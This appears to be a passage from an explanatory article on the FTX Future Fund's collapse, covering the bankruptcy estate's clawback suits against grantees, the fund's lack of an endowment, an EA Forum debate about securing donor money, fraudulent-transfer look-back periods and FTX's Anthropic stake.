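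The claim probably grew by exactly $1 million because the estate added a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, which Beckstead and colleagues had listed in their June 2022 update. If so, the two parts of the case may turn out differently, because the charity gave nothing of financial value for its grant, while the company could argue that it gave the investor a stake worth $1 million.

The case was unresolved in September 2026, when Manifund confirmed that it had hired Ellison. Piancey criticised the charity for "withholding funds from creditors", but no court has decided that Manifund owes the estate anything.

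On the day it sued Goodly, the estate also sued Spartz Philanthropies, a charity that does business as Rethink Charity and Nonlinear, over $571,000. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024) lists North Dimension, the company whose account held customers' deposits, among the plaintiffs. North Dimension was not a plaintiff in the Goodly case, so the estate may have traced some of the Spartz money to it.

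In another case, a customer claimed nearly $700,000 from the bankrupt companies over donations to FTX's charity. A Delaware bankruptcy judge rejected the claim on 12 August 2025, saying the customer had not shown that his allegations about what later happened to the donated funds were true (Geoghegan, 2025, *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11*).

The estate overcame the same kind of problem in the Goodly ruling, but at that stage it only had to allege where Goodly's money came from. If the case reaches trial, the estate will have to prove where the money came from, and its own chief executive has described how difficult that is.

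### Was any of the money clean?

The estate has published examples of tainted grants, but no grant-by-grant account. It alleged in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware that the bankrupt companies' assets "primarily" funded the Foundation's corporation, the same word the Future Fund's team had used about Bankman-Fried. Some of the money could therefore have come from elsewhere.

One possibility is the customers' own donations, which they chose to give to charity, although that money could have ended up in the same accounts as everything else. Another is the fees, since FTX had earned them. But if FTX was already insolvent when it donated the fees, the estate could still try to recover the money as a constructive fraudulent transfer.

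The donors may also have had clean money of their own. Alameda traded for about 18 months before FTX opened, so its profits from that period cannot have come from FTX customers' deposits. Beckstead had said that some grants might come from a board member's donor-advised fund, and a donor could have paid early profits into such a fund years before the Future Fund existed. Showing that a grant was clean would require the donor-advised fund's records, including the dates and sources of the donor's contributions. No known evidence links a particular grant to such a fund.

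## Why was there no endowment, and would one have protected the grants?

The Future Fund had no endowment because its donors supplied money as grants fell due, and Bankman-Fried said he lacked the cash to fund one in advance. An endowment of clean money, given early enough, would probably have protected the grants, but one funded with Alameda's money would probably have gone back to FTX's creditors.

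### "Pay as we go"

In October 2022 the New York Times asked Bankman-Fried whether he had set up an endowment for his giving. He said it was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was "not liquid enough for it to make sense to do an endowment", according to the story in Khaleej Times. His answer seems to have appeared in print only in mid-November, after FTX had filed for bankruptcy and too late to warn grant applicants.

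Someone is illiquid if they can't quickly turn what they own into cash. That fits Bankman-Fried, whose known wealth was mostly shares in private companies. A charity with a three-year grant was therefore relying on the donors to have cash in all three years.

Building a Stronger Future, a separate Bankman-Fried non-profit, had awarded the news organisation ProPublica a $5 million grant. Two-thirds of it was still unpaid when FTX collapsed, and ProPublica told its staff that this part was on hold.

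### What went unpaid

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they were "unable to perform our work or process grants", but gave no total for the commitments that would go unpaid. The best available figure is still the anonymous estimate of about $90 million in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. That is 56% of the $160 million in awards the fund had reported by 1 September, though the share would be lower if the fund made more awards after that.

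Other funders covered some of the gap. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with similar interests, recommended $753,162 for individual grantees' career transition plans and separately funded some of the affected organisations.

One of the two reasons the grants stopped was a lack of cash. FTX Foundation, Inc. held about $10.9 million when FTX went bankrupt, enough to pay about 12% of the missing $90 million, although other entities had also paid grants.

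The other reason was that the money might have been stolen. The team had "fundamental questions" about the businesses funding the Future Fund, and people who run a charity can't keep handing out money once they have good reason to think it belongs to someone else, even if the charity has plenty of it.

1Day Sooner, one of the fund's grantees, had received a promised $350,000 in August. It still had all of the money but told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to spend it. It had already spent an earlier Future Fund grant of $25,000, which had come from North Dimension, the company whose account held FTX customers' deposits.

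### How much money would a reserve have needed?

The figures below are for a hypothetical fund that spends $100 million a year. They don't account for inflation, and the five-year reserve also excludes investment returns. The last column compares each sum with Bankman-Fried's wealth when the fund launched, which Blockworks estimated at $22.5 billion.

| Reserve | Calculation | Cash needed | Share of $22.5 billion |
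|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent endowment paying out 5% a year | $100 million ÷ 0.05 | $2 billion | 8.9% |
| Five-year reserve | $100 million × 5 | $500 million | 2.2% |
| Cash for signed commitments only | unpaid grants in November 2022 | about $90 million | 0.4% |

Bankman-Fried's answer to the Times is a reasonable explanation for not having $2 billion in cash, but it is much less convincing for $90 million. The fund could have required the charity to have enough money to pay a grant in full before anyone signed it. This would have slowed the fund, since it reported $132 million of awards in its first four months, but grantees would have known that the money existed.

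### The argument on the EA Forum

Five days after the team resigned, Greg Colbourn argued in *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag?* (2022) that the donors should have given the Foundation shares or tokens early on. In his view, the Foundation should then have sold them for cash, under a board that people from FTX and Alameda did not control. Colbourn had done something similar on a small scale when he donated a building to a charity he founded, where the other two trustees could outvote him.

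Colbourn thought a foundation should protect itself against donors losing their fortunes, which can happen even without fraud. He also suggested that pressing for the money might have exposed FTX's fraud sooner.

One critic replied that giving everything in advance works only if donors have cash or shares they can easily give, and that many funders reasonably pay in money as they commit it. The critic doubted that Bankman-Fried could easily have sold a stake in a private company, because agreements with investors may restrict such sales.

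A professional investor disagreed, writing that foundations often receive private shares and that owners of popular start-ups commonly sold some of theirs at a modest discount in 2020 and 2021. Close friends of the investor had each taken tens of millions of dollars out of less exciting companies than FTX in 2021. The investor thought a good finance chief would have noticed that the Foundation depended on one group of companies and proposed a sale.

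Another commenter linked to a November 2022 Wall Street Journal report that Bankman-Fried had "cashed out" $300 million during a funding spree. If so, he had been able to sell shares for more than three times the amount later left unpaid. He could still have been short of cash in October 2022 if he had spent or reinvested the money by then. Still, the investor had the stronger argument on this point, because Bankman-Fried probably could have sold some shares in 2021.

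The plan depended on the sale. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that Bankman-Fried's wealth had fallen by nearly 94% and that one venture capital firm had written its FTX investment down to zero. A foundation that had kept its FTX shares would have had almost nothing left. Colbourn accepted that shares and tokens might have been too hard to sell, but still thought donating them would have been an improvement.

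The critic's stronger objection was that cash would not have helped either, because the team would still have had to stop payments and creditors would have claimed the money. The critic blamed the fraud rather than the way the Foundation was set up.

Commenters also expected a court to freeze the money. One, who was not a lawyer but had spent a summer working on fraud cases at the Federal Trade Commission, thought no judge would refuse a freeze. Another, who cited the bankruptcy code in detail, saw a good chance of one even with an independent board. These were informed guesses. The critic was probably right that it would take years to sort out, since more than three years after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the court in the Goodly case still had not decided whose money had paid for two grants.

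Colbourn argued that even if a foundation had to return the money, customers would be better off than if the money had stayed with FTX and Alameda. That seems right, since Alameda could not have lost it in the meantime.

The commenters were more forgiving of the staff. One pointed out that Beckstead's team had little leverage over the donors and that its only other option was probably to refuse the jobs. Another accepted this but wished the team had been more open with grantees about the arrangement. A third proposed that anyone reporting how much a donor has pledged should also report how much the donor has given.

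### The comparison with Good Ventures

Colbourn originally held up Open Philanthropy as the better model. He believed it had a few billion dollars of its own and that its main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, held only two of five board seats. Commenters pointed out that the money belonged to Good Ventures, a separate foundation that pays the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. In November 2022, Moskovitz and Tuna held two of the three seats on Good Ventures' board.

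Good Ventures had more than $3 billion in June 2020, so its grants did not depend on the couple's finances in any particular month, even though they controlled the board. An independent board protects against a different risk, that donors will use their control to change or stop the grants. The FTX Foundation had neither an endowment nor an independent board.

### How far back can a bankruptcy estate go?

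Colbourn assumed that the estate could recover only payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, so money given in 2021 would be safe. But the 90-day limit is for preferences, which are payments that favour one creditor over the others shortly before a bankruptcy. The limit is one year if the creditor is an insider, such as a director of the company. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024), a preference has to be a payment on an existing debt, so an ordinary gift doesn't qualify, although a payment on a legally binding pledge might.

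The more important rules for charities are those on fraudulent transfers, which have longer periods:

| Rule | Period | Earliest date, counting back from FTX's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, ordinary creditor | 90 days | 13 August 2022 |
| Preference, insider | 1 year | 11 November 2021 |
| Fraudulent transfer, federal law | 2 years | 11 November 2020 |
| Fraudulent transfer, Delaware or California law | usually 4 years | 11 November 2018 |

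The federal period began three months before FTX announced the Foundation, so it covers every gift the Foundation ever received from the bankrupt companies.

Another section of the U.S. Code also lets an estate use state law. For intentional fraud, FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 6. Commerce and Trade § 1309* allows four years to bring a claim or, if later, one year from when the claimant could reasonably have discovered the transfer. California has a similar rule with a seven-year limit, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. These longer periods would matter mainly for older gifts, such as early Alameda profits paid into a donor-advised fund.

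Congress added an exception for charitable gifts in the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. It has several limits, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- The donor has to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company.
- The gift can be up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if that fits the donor's usual practice.
- The gift has to be cash or a financial instrument, so a gift of crypto tokens could lead to a dispute over whether they count.
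- The exception covers only constructive fraudulent transfers. A donor who meant to cheat creditors gets no protection.

The same exception applies when an estate sues under state law.

### Two hypothetical gifts of $100 million

Suppose first that Bankman-Fried had given the Foundation $100 million of clean personal money in 2021, while he was solvent. The FTX estate could not have recovered the money, because it would never have belonged to the bankrupt companies. If he had later gone bankrupt himself, his creditors could not have called the gift a constructive fraudulent transfer as long as it left him solvent and able to pay his debts. They would have had to prove that he intended to cheat them. The Foundation would very likely have kept the money, without needing the charitable exception.

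The exception would have mattered if he had been insolvent. To qualify, he would have needed either an income of at least $667 million that year, to stay within the 15% limit, or a record of giving on that scale.

It is hard to find $100 million that fits the description. Blockworks reported that FTX's new management was looking into legal claims against the executives who had received $3.2 billion from the companies, so money in Bankman-Fried's own account might not have been safe from such claims. Selling FTX shares in 2021 would have raised a similar problem, because the buyers would have paid a price based on a false picture of the company and could have accused him of cheating them.

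Alameda's profits from before FTX opened would have been safer, but there may have been hardly any left. A former employee, commenting under the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, guessed that the Japanese bitcoin trade had made $10 million to $30 million, and wrote that bad trades and mismanagement had lost nearly all of it before a group of staff left in 2018. This is one person's memory, and the commenter was unsure of the amount. Even $30 million would have paid for less than four months of the Future Fund's planned budget.

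If Alameda had given the $100 million in 2022, the gift would have been well within the two-year period, and the charitable exception would not have applied because Alameda was a company. Alameda would have received nothing of financial value in return, so the estate would only have had to prove that Alameda was insolvent or in similar financial trouble. The estate could also have argued that the gift was part of the fraud, as it did in the Goodly case.

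An independent board would not have changed this, because the law protects an honest recipient only to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange. A charity that had already spent its reserve on grants could have owed money it no longer had.

The board would also have waited a long time to learn whether it had to repay. An estate normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue over fraudulent transfers, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*. FTX's deadline was 11 November 2024, and the estate sued Goodly three days before it. The estate had announced much earlier that it would sue to recover payments that recipients did not return voluntarily, with interest from the date of each lawsuit (a commenter quotes the press release in *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, another EA Forum discussion). A cautious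 board would have left the $100 million untouched for those two years, and grantees would have had to wait or look elsewhere.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX's stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude chatbot, could have paid for the Future Fund many times over. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, which later shrank as Anthropic raised more money, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The investment cost as much as the five-year reserve in the table above.

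The Anthropic shares belonged to the companies, not the charity, so the estate could sell them to repay customers. Fortune (2025) reported that a sale in March 2024 brought in more than $880 million. In November 2026, days before Anthropic was due to go public, its proposed share price implied a valuation of up to about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, 1% of the company would be worth about $14 billion, or 140 years of the Future Fund's planned spending.

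If FTX had given the shares to the Foundation when it bought them, the gift would have been less than a year old when the Future Fund's team resigned. Grigera Naón writes that Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for other investments at the time. The estate would have had strong reason to sue for the shares and a good chance of recovering them.
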